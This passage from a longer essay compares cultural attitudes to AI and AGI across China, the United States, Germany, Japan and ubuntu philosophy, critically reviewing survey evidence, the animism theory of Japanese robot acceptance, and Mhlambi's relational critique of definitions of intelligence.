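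If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American respondent will rate control higher than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The Chinese respondent will rate connection higher about 79% of the time and will want AI to have more influence about 87% of the time. The groups therefore differ least on control, the question that comes up most often in arguments about AGI.

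### Other explanations for the gaps

The groups differed in more than culture, so attributing 5%, 17% or 33% of the variance to culture goes too far. The Chinese respondents averaged 32 years old, compared with 40 for European Americans and 37 for African Americans. About 70% of the Chinese respondents were men, compared with roughly half of the Americans, and they placed themselves higher on their country's income ladder.

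Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and how familiar people said they were with AI. The gap on control between European Americans and Chinese shrank only from 0.49 to 0.44, and the gap on connection grew slightly, from 1.20 to 1.25. So these four factors, at least as the survey measured them, don't explain the results. The researchers did not control for education, occupation or politics. They name other omitted variables, including a person's need to belong, tolerance of ambiguity and fear of losing a job to AI.

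The researchers recruited participants through online survey platforms, with the Chinese sample recruited in Beijing, though its members came from various regions. People who answer surveys online in a capital city may be unusually comfortable with technology. About a third of the Chinese participants failed the attention checks, compared with 11% of European Americans and 15% of African Americans. The results were the same when the analysis included the participants who failed.

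The differences might also reflect how people answer surveys. If Chinese respondents tended to avoid the ends of any scale, that could pull their rating of control down from the American level towards the midpoint of 3. But it would raise their rating of connection only as far as 3, and they rated it 3.81. A tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks would explain the high rating for connection but not the lower one for control. No single response habit easily explains both results, so the difference in connection is probably more than an artefact of how people use scales. The difference in control is smaller and easier to attribute to such habits.

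Translation is harder to rule out. The main study measured control and connection with one question each, and researchers can't test a single question for measurement invariance. They could use the public data to test the nine forced choices, but Ge and colleagues report only that these items gave consistent results across the whole sample. One of the nine asked whether AI should behave "consistently" or "differently" across situations, and 89% of the Chinese respondents chose "differently", compared with 33% of European Americans. One reader might take "differently" to mean unreliable and another adaptable, even if both want the same kind of AI.

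People in the two countries also use different products and read different news. Asking how familiar people are with AI doesn't capture this, because two people can be equally familiar with very different systems. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) found that people in China, Europe and the United States held similar views of ordinary traffic cameras but different views of cameras with AI. It suggests that Chinese people may accept the AI cameras more readily because they already encounter AI in payments and policing, though it did not test this. Exposure may also explain differences between Western countries. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Americans supported AI moderation for accuracy, safety and less bias more strongly than Germans did, and links this to America's greater involvement with AI.

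Ge and colleagues' theory links the relationship people want with their environment to what they want from AI, but they asked about the first in the pilot study and the second in the main study. They therefore can't show that the individuals who want their surroundings to influence them are the same ones who want connection with AI. Statistically, the ratings of control and connection do account for part of the difference in preferred influence. But people gave all these answers in one sitting, and the questions overlap, since one of the nine pairs asks whether AI should keep "a personal connection with people".

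The results for the two American groups make this gap harder to explain. The groups did not differ significantly in how they saw themselves in the pilot study, but they did differ in how much connection they wanted with AI. The pilot may have been too small to detect a real difference, or something else may make African Americans more interested in connection.

Culture is still a reasonable explanation for part of the result, especially the findings on connection. The researchers call their findings preliminary and say that their groups are not "essentialized or monolithic". Both that caution and the 3.72 figure count against citing the survey as proof that Chinese people don't want to control AI.

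### Risks and benefits in Germany and China

A second comparison, with different questions and another Western country, also finds more favourable views in China. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They judged how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

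On average, the Chinese respondents rated risk at +4 and the Germans at +18. The Chinese rated benefit at +22 and overall value at +20, while the Germans rated them at +7 and −12. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the developments were.

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how each group combined risk and benefit into an overall judgment. Leaving out a small term that was not significant, and letting each rating run from −1 to +1, the equations are:

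Germany: value = −0.10 − 0.34 × risk + 0.72 × benefit

China: value = +0.10 − 0.46 × risk + 0.48 × benefit

A development that people consider neutral in both risk and benefit gets an overall value of −0.10 in Germany and +0.10 in China. If both groups rate risk and benefit at 0.5, the values are almost the same, at −0.10 − 0.17 + 0.36 = +0.09 in Germany and +0.10 − 0.23 + 0.24 = +0.11 in China. An increase in perceived risk lowered the Chinese respondents' overall judgment more than the Germans', but the Chinese respondents started from a more favourable position. Brauner and colleagues suspect that trust in government may be part of the reason for that starting position.

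This study is weak evidence about national attitudes. The researchers found participants through friends, colleagues and relatives, and most were highly educated. People counted as Chinese if they gave China as their country of origin, so some may have been living in Germany. The two groups also scored almost the same on a standard questionnaire's measure of positive attitudes to AI, with 4.34 for China and 4.32 for Germany. Whether their attitudes differed depends partly on which questions one considers.

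Most of the Chinese respondents here were women, whereas most of those in the Stanford survey were men. Both Chinese samples were more favourable to AI than the Western ones, so an excess of men can't explain both results.

### Later and larger surveys

No one seems to have repeated the Stanford survey. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that direct cross-cultural studies of this question remain scarce and that most of the evidence concerns attitudes and trust. The closest work to a replication is *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025), which reports two studies with a total of 1,659 people. Students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking with a chatbot, relative to talking with a human, more than students with a European background did. They also approved more of other people who bonded with a chatbot. A tendency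 to see chatbots as humanlike helped explain the difference.

*How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* reports an experiment in which Chinese participants saw more warmth and human likeness in a service robot than Americans did, but no more competence. These studies support the finding on connection but did not cover control.

The contrast between East and West holds less well once more countries are included. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil saw AI as more humanlike than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If interdependence were the main cause, Japan and South Korea should not be in the same group as the United States. Making the AI more humanlike also lowered Japanese participants' trust in it. Ge and colleagues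 suggest that designers experiment with AI that has "needs" of its own, and the Japanese result is a good reason to test such ideas before assuming they suit a whole region.

Opinion polls reach far more people but use vaguer questions. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) cites a 47-country KPMG survey in which 69% of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, Stanford University's yearly AI Index found that more than 85% of people in China see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% in the United States. Both gaps are large, but the two figures for China differ by at least 16 points, so the wording or the choice of respondents also matters considerably.

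Wang warns against taking Chinese acceptance at face value. Chinese censors remove criticism of state goals, and the authorities have dismantled many of the independent groups that might turn private worries into public pressure. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned that a proposed national cyber identification system would extend state control, censors deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censorship could affect polls by keeping people from hearing objections and by making them reluctant to voice any.

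Asterisk gives an economic and historical explanation. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost jobs in the state sector, and many people learned that nobody would help those who failed to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the fear that missing one opportunity means missing everything. Because refusing AI seems impossible, someone with this fear might tell a pollster that it is beneficial. This fear is less likely to have affected answers to the Stanford survey, which asked about an ideal AI rather than whether to accept available AI.

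Wealth and recent growth may matter as well. Brauner and colleagues describe an earlier eight-country survey in which people in the United States, Canada and Australia were mostly worried about AI, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were mostly excited. But wealth can't fully explain these attitudes. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with only 16% of people in South Korea, which is also rich. "The West" is also too broad a category. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds a shared pessimism in English-speaking countries, including the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain.

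Attitudes to AI also change faster than a culture's idea of the self plausibly could. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 9 in China, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the AI Index chapter on polls. S. Wang's 2025 survey of 20 countries tested the effect of culture more directly by including standard measures of national culture. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, being male, young or highly educated explained positive views of AI better than national culture did.

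These results are compatible with Ge and colleagues' findings, because people can like AI without wanting a connection with it. Americans seem only modestly less excited about AI companionship than people elsewhere. Stanford HAI reports that 52% of people worldwide felt some excitement about it, compared with 42% in the United States.

### From a home assistant to AGI

None of the six scenarios in the Stanford survey describes AGI. Each involves an AI with one area of work, which its users could presumably replace if it did badly. Control over a home assistant might mean being able to overrule it about the heating, while control over AGI might mean being able to stop a system on which banks, hospitals and armies depend. Someone can therefore want a home assistant to have a will of its own without wanting the same for AGI.

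The word "people" in the question about control is also ambiguous when applied to AGI. In a home, it naturally means the household. With AGI, it could mean users, the company that built the system or a government. A person might want more power for one of these and less for another, and the survey can't distinguish between these wishes.

A few of the statements that Brauner and colleagues used come closer to AGI:

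| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Risk, China | Risk, Germany | Value, China | Value, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | +40 | +15 | −7 | +10 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +7 | +70 | −4 | −67 |
| is always subordinate to us in working life | −33 | +6 | +56 | +22 |
| destroys humanity | +14 | −21 | −5 | −38 |

The Chinese respondents were more worried than the Germans by AI that is more intelligent than people, but much less worried by AI that people can't control. They also had a more favorable view than the Germans of AI that always stays subordinate at work, so they probably didn't simply lack interest in control.

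These rows are weak evidence because only about a dozen people in each country rated each statement. In the last row, the Germans gave the destruction of humanity a risk score below zero, yet elsewhere in the survey they rated AI that increases social justice as highly risky, at +83. Some of them may have misread the question, or a few odd answers may have moved the average. Still, the table suggests that people separate high intelligence from loss of control, so their feelings about one don't reliably predict their feelings about the other.

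Better evidence on extreme risks comes from a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation as *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* The students were optimistic about AI but strongly supported regulating it. They ranked misaligned AI last among the most likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Yet according to another summary of the survey, "existential risk" came third among their worries about AI itself, after surveillance and misinformation. The same students give quite different impressions depending on whether they are asked if AI could threaten humanity or if it is the most likely threat. Surveillance is a sensitive subject in China, so their willingness to express concern about it suggests that fear of the authorities didn't silence all of them.

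The public's preferences may also be a poor guide to the views of the people building AGI. In the United States, 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public, according to Stanford HAI. That 50-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between China and the United States in the KPMG survey, though the questions differ.

Everyday experience of AI has also changed since Ge and colleagues published their survey in May 2024. Asterisk reports that in 2026 thousands of people in China queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite official warnings about its security. Most of the survey's respondents had to imagine AI with autonomy to say whether they wanted it. People who have since used an agent might answer differently, whether it booked the wrong train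 or handled a month of paperwork without a mistake.

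## Japan: does animism explain attitudes to intelligent machines?

Japan is the usual example of a society that welcomes intelligent machines. The common explanation is animism, the belief that objects can have spirits as people and animals do. Animism is part of Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, and some writers find a similar outlook in Japanese Buddhism. According to this argument, animism and the friendly robots of Japanese comics lead people to see advanced AI as a companion, while Westerners see it as a rival. If so, Japanese people could accept an American definition of AGI and still feel quite differently from Americans about building it.

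The claim has supporters inside and outside Japan. In MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, Joi Ito, the lab's former director, contrasts Shinto with religions that treat humans as special. He also wonders whether an old fear of slave revolts feeds the Western fear of robots. Osamu Tezuka, who created the robot hero Astro Boy, credited Buddhism. The Dish's *Robots And Religion, East And West* (2010) quotes the American roboticist Heather Knight making the animist argument.

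Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"), traces the idea to a 1973 speech by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao. Umesao told a design congress in Kyoto that the gods had begun to live in buildings, machines and tools as well as in plants and insects. His evidence was that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and set out rice cakes for their televisions. Ten years later another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno, called this attitude "techno-animism".

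Supporters disagree about which tradition is responsible. Those who credit Shinto contrast Japan with the West, while Okuno credits Buddhism and contrasts all of East Asia with Western Europe. Of the two, only Shinto would set Japan apart from South Korea.

Either version holds only if people think that a manufactured object can have a spirit or a mind, think this of robots and AI in particular, and are friendlier to these machines as a result. They must also stay friendly when a machine can outperform them, as AGI could but a robot dog can't.

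### Spirits in machines

There is some evidence that Japanese people hold animist beliefs. Kureha, who rejects the animism theory overall, cites a survey in which Japanese students were more likely than British and Irish students to say that both living and non-living things have life or a soul. In another survey, they were more likely than American students to say that a soul can inhabit an object. These answers are considered judgments, unlike the automatic impression of life that people in every culture get from shapes moving on a screen. Nobody treats those shapes as living things.

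In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) recall interviews in which Japanese roboticists often gave Shinto animism as the reason Japan accepts robots, though none of them admitted to believing in it.

In *Robot Companions*, Gygi calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", meaning what observers think Japanese people think. Two of the standard examples seem weaker on inspection. In the early 1980s many factories held ceremonies to consecrate new robots, but they dropped the practice as robots became common. The makers of a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery told a visiting journalist about its practical advantages, which were that it never forgot an anniversary and performed the service free.

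The ancient tradition behind the claim is also doubtful. Historians know very little about early Shinto, and Gygi argues that its image as a gentle religion of nature owes much to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s. The related idea that Japanese people always lived in harmony with nature is doubtful too. In antiquity and again before industrialisation, they cut down so much forest that they endangered the timber supply. According to a history that Kureha cites, the shogunate and the villages had practical reasons for saving the forests, which they did by limiting felling and planting trees.

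Japanese folklore has long included stories of tools that gain spirits and come to life after many years of use. But these tools often curse people, so the stories are poor evidence that people would see a machine as a friend because it has a spirit.

### Minds in machines

There is better evidence that Japanese people see more of a mind in robots. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) notes that some studies find people in China and Japan more likely to attribute minds to machines than people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022), participants rated robots from 1 to 5 on scales such as "mechanical" to "organic". The Japanese average was 2.56 and the American average was 2.23. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a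 randomly chosen Japanese participant would rate robots as more lifelike than a randomly chosen American would about 61% of the time. Both averages were below the midpoint of 3, so both groups leaned towards seeing robots as lifeless.

Animist beliefs may matter outside Japan too. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, found that such beliefs helped to predict how far people saw minds and spirits in a robot. Only two of the 270 people in their first experiment came from Japan. In their second, Western participants' perception of robots depended more on treating the robot as human, and East Asian participants' more on explaining its behaviour through mental states. If this result holds up, someone in Tokyo might think an AI has a mind without thinking of it as a sort of human.

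But people can see a mind in something and still dislike it. In a Japanese study that Kureha describes, children who thought of a robot as humanlike kicked and hit it anyway, some for fun. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the United States, belief in AI minds and opposition to building them both grew between 2021 and 2023. In its 2023 national survey, one in five Americans believed that some AI was already sentient, or able to have good and bad experiences, while 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans.

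### Are Japanese people warmer towards robots?

The best-known test is *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, by Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007). They gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire of 14 statements about robots, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". Answers ran from 1 to 5, and lower scores meant a more positive attitude. About half the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

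| Country | People | From Aibo communities | Interacting with robots | Robots' effect on society | Emotions and robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
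| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

The Japanese participants were comfortable interacting with robots, more so than the Germans and the Chinese but no more so than the Americans or the British. Their average attitude to robots having emotions was the most negative of any group, though only the difference from Germany was statistically significant. This fits poorly with the animism theory, under which a robot with feelings should seem less strange in Japan than elsewhere.

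Aibo fans were much more positive than other participants, and their share of the sample ranged from 24% to 63% across countries, so some of the differences between countries may be differences between hobbyists and students. The study is good evidence against a large and obvious Japanese enthusiasm for robots, but not a sound basis for ranking the seven countries. An earlier study with the same questionnaire, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005), found that Japanese participants were more worried than Dutch and Chinese participants about what robots would do to society.

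MacDorman and colleagues emailed random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University to avoid overrepresenting robot fans. They asked participants directly about robots and gave them an implicit association test, in which people sort pictures and words with two keys as fast as they can. Someone who links robots with pleasant words should be faster when the two share a key.

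Since 95% of the Osaka participants were men, the fairest comparison is between men. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.76 and the American men −2.23. The Japanese men also said they felt slightly warmer towards robots than the American men did. Both groups scored −0.40 on the implicit test, meaning they tended to link pleasant words with humans. Both also linked weapons more with robots than with humans, and this link was somewhat stronger among the Americans.

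*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with Japanese and Dutch participants. In the first experiment, the Japanese averaged 38 on the robot questionnaire and the Dutch 44, on a scale from 14 (most positive) to 70 (most negative). This difference just missed statistical significance. In the second experiment, with older participants, the averages were almost identical. The implicit test showed no significant national difference in either experiment. More than half of the recruits didn't complete the study, which makes small differences hard to trust.

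Japanese people may describe warmer attitudes to intelligent machines partly because they wish to fit the national image, which would explain why the gap doesn't appear in implicit tests, where people sort words at speed. But implicit tests are disputed, and they may measure what people have seen in films as readily as what they feel. It is safer to say that Japanese attitudes are only slightly warmer, where they are warmer at all.

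South Korea provides a test of the Buddhist version of the theory. Kureha summarises a comparison of students in which the Koreans, like the Americans, had both strong positive and strong negative images of robots, while the Japanese had neither.

### Robots that look human

The clearest difference is in attitudes to one kind of robot. Castelo and Sarvary showed people one of four pictures and asked how comfortable they would feel, on a scale from 0 to 10. One picture showed Kuri, a small home robot, and another showed Nadine, a robot with humanlike skin and hair. The other two were the same photograph of the woman Nadine was modelled on, labelled as a human in one and as a perfect robot copy in the other.

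The label "robot" lowered comfort with the same photograph from 8.35 to 4.61 among the Americans and from 7.42 to 5.68 among the Japanese, so the drop was about twice as large among the Americans. The Japanese were also more comfortable with Nadine (5.19, against 3.34 for the Americans). The two groups were about equally comfortable with Kuri, and in an earlier experiment Americans were more comfortable than Japanese with simple robots.

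The third experiment comes closest to the idea of an artificial mind. Participants read about a customer-service robot that either could or could not understand and express emotions. Americans were less comfortable when the robot had these humanlike mental abilities, but Japanese participants were not.

These results fit better with the theory that Western religion makes people protective of human uniqueness than with the theory that Japanese people love machines. They also fit the finding that people who saw robots as more lifelike were more comfortable with them. But nobody measured religious belief, so the religious explanation is a guess about why two groups of internet users differed. Other studies have conflicting results. Kureha cites one that found Americans were more at ease with humanoid robots than Japanese people were. In a study described in the previous section, making AI more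 humanlike lowered Japanese participants' trust.

### Jobs, ageing and the national image

Job security, rather than any special affection for robots, could explain why Japan has so many. In 2000 it had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. MacDorman and colleagues point out that Japanese companies usually retrained workers whose jobs robots took over, while American companies more often dismissed them. Workers with jobs for life have less reason to fear machines, whatever their religion. This explanation, unlike animism, implies that resistance to robots should grow as lifetime employment disappears.

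Training many robotics engineers may also have increased Japan's demand for robots, because the engineers had an interest in finding new uses for them. American lawyers have similarly helped to increase the demand for lawsuits.

An ageing population gives the government another motive. Some planners prefer care robots to a large number of foreign care workers. Kureha reports that in 2011 the city of Nanto gave the robot seal Paro an entry in the family register. Long-term foreign residents can't have an entry unless they become citizens. Celebrating Paro's entry as openness to non-human beings overlooks the foreign residents whom the same system excludes.

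Officials and companies have also promoted the image of a robot-loving country. The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010) describes a bestseller called *Robots Will Rescue Japan!* and an economy ministry forecast that Japan's robot industry would dominate the world market this century. Gygi argues that anthropologists who explain modern robots by ancient animism repeat the government's branding.

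Exposure to robots is another popular explanation, which *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* lists alongside history and religion. The explanation has been too flexible so far, because researchers have used it to account for both Japanese warmth, since familiar things seem normal, and Japanese worry, since familiarity reveals faults. Studies also differ on which group had more exposure. The Osaka academics had far more experience of robots than the Indiana ones, but Castelo and Sarvary's Japanese participants saw robots in the media less often than the Americans did.

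### What the stories are about

Fiction is the most plausible cultural influence, partly because it is recent and nearly everyone knows it. In the Czech play that introduced the word "robot" in 1921, robots revolt against people, and Hollywood has retold that story many times, as in *Terminator*. Japanese comics more often have both good and bad robots. Bartneck and colleagues observe that a good robot may fight a human villain or a bad robot.

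But the heroes of these stories aren't all independent minds. Astro Boy has feelings and chooses to fight crime, though only after the scientist who built him to replace a son rejects him. A boy operates Ironman, from 1956, by remote control, and Gundam is a giant suit of armour with a human pilot. A child who loves Gundam may be dreaming of more power for people, not of an AI that makes its own decisions. The West also has friendly robots, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*.

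Several Japanese robotics professors and students told interviewers that comics had drawn them to the field as children, though some of their colleagues doubted it. No study described here separates the effect of stories from the effect of religion, since the same people grow up with both.

### From robots to AI

Almost all this research concerns machines with bodies, and people may feel differently about software. Vocabulary offers a hint of how Japanese speakers distinguish human from machine intelligence. The word for AI, 人工知能 (*jinkō chinō*), contains *chinō*, a term for measurable mental ability that also appears in the word for IQ. *No Single Intelligence Fits All*, published by Imminent, a translation company's research centre, distinguishes *chinō* from *chisei*, a cultivated intellect, and from "reading the air", the skill of sensing what a situation requires. By its account, people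 credit machines with *chinō* but not ordinarily with the other two. This resembles the Luo distinction between *rieko* and *luoro*, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that Japanese culture barely separates people from machines. However, the page relies on one linguist's comments, so a proper survey is needed to test its account.

Roboticists draw a version of this boundary too. One of them, Sugano, distinguishes between robots that affect a person's *kokoro* (heart or mind), robots that understand it, and robots that have a *kokoro* of their own. *What makes AI 'intelligent' and 'caring'?* describes the last kind as science fiction and links it to superintelligence.

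Adoption figures are poor evidence of affection for robots. A factory's decision to buy a welding robot doesn't show that its workers would trust an AI with their medical records. Japanese manufacturers supply about 45% of the world's robots, according to Diana and colleagues, and in 2020 Japan was the second-largest market for industrial robots. The largest was China, which has no Shinto tradition. Diana and colleagues also cite a study in which Japanese participants accepted and trusted robots less than Germans did.

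### Yamakawa's case for coexistence

Some Japanese researchers do work on AGI itself. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit organisation that began in 2015, hopes for a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity. It plans to build machine-learning modules that correspond to parts of the brain and connect them as the brain does. This plan is based on the structure of the brain and requires no belief in spirits, although the hope for harmony may sound like the animist idea of a machine companion.

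Hiroshi Yamakawa, who helped found the Initiative, has also proposed a field of research called "post-singularity symbiosis". Its researchers would assume a future in which people can no longer control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, and look for ways people could survive and live well. They would study how such a system might behave, how people could still influence it and how people could adapt.

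Writers also use the Japanese word for symbiosis, 共生 (*kyōsei*), for living in harmony with nature. Kureha remarks that applying it to robots already treats them as living things. Yamakawa's vocabulary may therefore owe something to tradition, or at least to modern talk about tradition. The argument depends on the premise that control may not last, and doesn't seem to need the tradition.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why someone might accept that premise. Suppose people have a 99% chance of keeping control in any given year. The chance of keeping it for a century is:

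0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%

If the yearly risk of losing control stays at 1%, planning only for success would be reckless. But if the risk starts at 1% and better methods halve it each year, the chance of keeping control indefinitely is about 98%. Researchers who disagree about coexistence may disagree about whether the risk will stay constant or fall, and Shinto beliefs have no bearing on that question.

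A harder objection is that a superintelligence people can't control also has no obvious need of them, so anyone hoping for harmony has to explain why the more powerful party would maintain it. Treating the machine as a companion doesn't explain this, because companionship requires goodwill on both sides, and the robot studies measured only people's attitudes.

Planning for coexistence does not imply wanting it, either. Someone who wanted firm control over AI and no connection with it could still support Yamakawa's research as a precaution in case control fails.

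## Ubuntu and the idea of a self-contained intelligent agent

Yamakawa hopes that people can live in harmony with machines they no longer control. Harmony is also central to ubuntu, a southern African moral philosophy, but its supporters use harmony to explain what makes someone a person. If people become persons through their relations with others, a self-contained intelligence may be a poor model for a machine. Some writers criticize AI on this basis, though the philosophers they draw on disagree about what a person is.

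*Ubuntu* means "humanness" in the Nguni languages, which include Zulu and Xhosa. The usual summary is the saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, which *African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals* translates as "a person is a person through other persons". Philosophers call the general view relational personhood.

### Three accounts of the person

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave the most demanding account of communal personhood in a well-known essay on traditional African thought. He started from a line by the Kenyan scholar John Mbiti: "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am." Menkiti concluded that the community, rather than a fixed quality such as reason or memory, defines someone as a person. In his view, a newborn is human but not yet a person. People become persons by meeting the obligations of their place in the community, which some fail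 to do.

Beck and Oyowe (2018), in *Who gets a place in Person-Space?*, identify three conditions for personhood in Menkiti's view. A person must be a human being with ties to others in a community, must have a mature capacity for reasoning and moral judgment, and must use that capacity to live by the community's norms, in a way that others recognise. Together the conditions are sufficient, but each is also necessary, so a brilliant hermit with no obligations to others would not count as a person.

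The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti had overstated a good point. In *Person and community in African thought*, Gyekye (2002) agrees that nobody is self-sufficient and quotes a maxim of the Akan people of Ghana that a person is not a palm tree, which is complete in itself. But he argues that the community only partly makes the person. People are also rational by nature, capable of virtue and able to choose. The community nurtures these capacities but does not create them, so people can step back from its values and reject them.

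Gyekye also disputes Menkiti's evidence. Menkiti had noted that English speakers call a baby "it", as if it were not yet a person. Gyekye is surprised that anyone would draw conclusions about African thought from English grammar, and points out that Akan uses the same pronoun for a baby, an old man and a dog. Menkiti had also noted that people mourn a child with less ceremony than an elder. Gyekye replies that the Akan hold back because they believe too much grief could make the mother infertile. The Akan do say of a cruel man that "he is not a person", but Gyekye takes this as a judgment of the man's conduct and argues that people can lose social status but not personhood.

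Gyekye calls his position moderate communitarianism. It puts duties before rights but keeps rights to property, free speech and equal treatment, which a community may occasionally override to protect its own good.

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher in Johannesburg, is less concerned with who counts as a person than with which acts are right. In *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, Metz (2014) builds a theory on two kinds of relationship. In one, people share a way of life, feeling that they belong together and taking part in joint projects. In the other, they care for each other's quality of life, each helping for the other person's sake, usually out of sympathy. Together, these are roughly what English speakers call friendship, or love in a broad sense. On this theory, an act is wrong roughly because it is unfriendly. Metz gives moral standing to any being capable of relating in these ways, so nobody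 has to earn it through good conduct.

### Mhlambi's argument about AI

Sabelo Mhlambi applied relational personhood to AI in a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. In its opening, which The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality* reprints, he writes that the development of AI "has depended on the traditional Western view of personhood as rationality". His argument runs roughly as follows:

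1. Western thinkers have traditionally defined a person as an individual who reasons.
2. AI researchers took this picture as their model for machines.
3. The picture is wrong, because people are persons through their relations with others.
4. The picture has long served to exclude people, through racism, sexism and colonial rule, and AI repeats those exclusions.
5. People should therefore judge AI by its service to the community and not by how well it reasons.

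The claim about Western thinkers fairly describes a dominant tradition, but not all of Western thought. Beck and Oyowe compare Menkiti with Marya Schechtman, a Western philosopher who thinks that being a person depends on having a place in a social world where others treat one as a person. One of her cases is Carla, a child with a severe brain condition who would never develop mature moral judgment, but whose family played with her, sang to her and cared for her. Schechtman counts her as a person, but Carla doesn't meet Menkiti's conditions for being one. And Gyekye lists rationality among the essential attributes of a person. So contrasting Western reason with African relationships doesn't correctly describe even these three philosophers.

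The historical evidence is mixed on whether AI researchers adopted the picture of a person as a self-contained reasoner. Many definitions of AGI centre on reasoning by a single system, but a researcher can try to build a machine that reasons well without believing that reasoning makes someone a person.

How much is wrong with the Western picture depends on whether Menkiti or Gyekye is right. Mhlambi is closer to Menkiti. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that, in Mhlambi's account, people can lose personhood by harming their community and later regain it. If Gyekye is right, the Western picture is incomplete rather than false, and the remedy would be to add relationships to reason, not replace reason with them.

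The claim about exclusion has the best evidence behind it and depends least on the philosophy. Mhlambi says that machine learning copies discriminatory patterns in its data, and that the apparent rationality of machines hides this. Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans, few of which went to women. The model may score women too low even if everyone who built it believes in ubuntu, because the fault is in the data. Ubuntu adds an account of why this is wrong. Mhlambi treats the harms that AI causes as violations of relational personhood, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He also makes an economic complaint that someone could accept without any theory of the person. Stanford HAI reports his view that AI takes data and power from marginalised communities and sends the profits to people who are already rich.

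Mhlambi proposes to judge AI by whether it serves social progress, social harmony and human dignity, rather than by rationality. In an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), he accepts that seeking fairness and consensus will often make AI slower to build, and says "that's fine". *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), his later work with Tiribelli, keeps the principle of autonomy but rethinks it in relational terms, which sounds closer to Gyekye's view.

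These are sensible standards for deciding whether to use a system, but they don't replace a measure of what it can do. A patient may care a great deal about how a hospital treats families and still want to know whether its surgeons are competent.

### Does an agent with goals have to be an individual?

Legg and Hutter's definition, which measures how well an agent achieves goals in many environments, is less open to Mhlambi's criticism than it looks. The agent in their formula is only a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far, with no assumptions about persons. A village council follows such a rule as much as a robot does, so the formula can measure a group.

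Individualism can still enter through the choice of reward. Metz's examples of ubuntu include *letsema*, the custom of moving from field to field to bring in everyone's harvest together. Suppose a farmer can harvest 6 rows a day. Her field is ripe on Monday and her neighbour's on Tuesday, the neighbour is ill, and rain will ruin whatever is left on Wednesday. The farmer's total reward depends on what the designer of the test decides to count:

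her own rows only: 6 if she helps, 6 if she doesn't

rows saved in both fields: 6 + 6 = 12 if she helps, 6 if she doesn't

By the first count, an agent that stays at home on Tuesday is as intelligent as one that helps, but by the second it is less intelligent. The formula works with either count, so it describes behaviour, and whoever picks the environments chooses the values.

A follower of Menkiti could object that the farmer's duty to her neighbour isn't a source of reward, because meeting such duties is part of what makes her a person. The formula can't express that idea, but measuring her ability doesn't require deciding what makes her a person.

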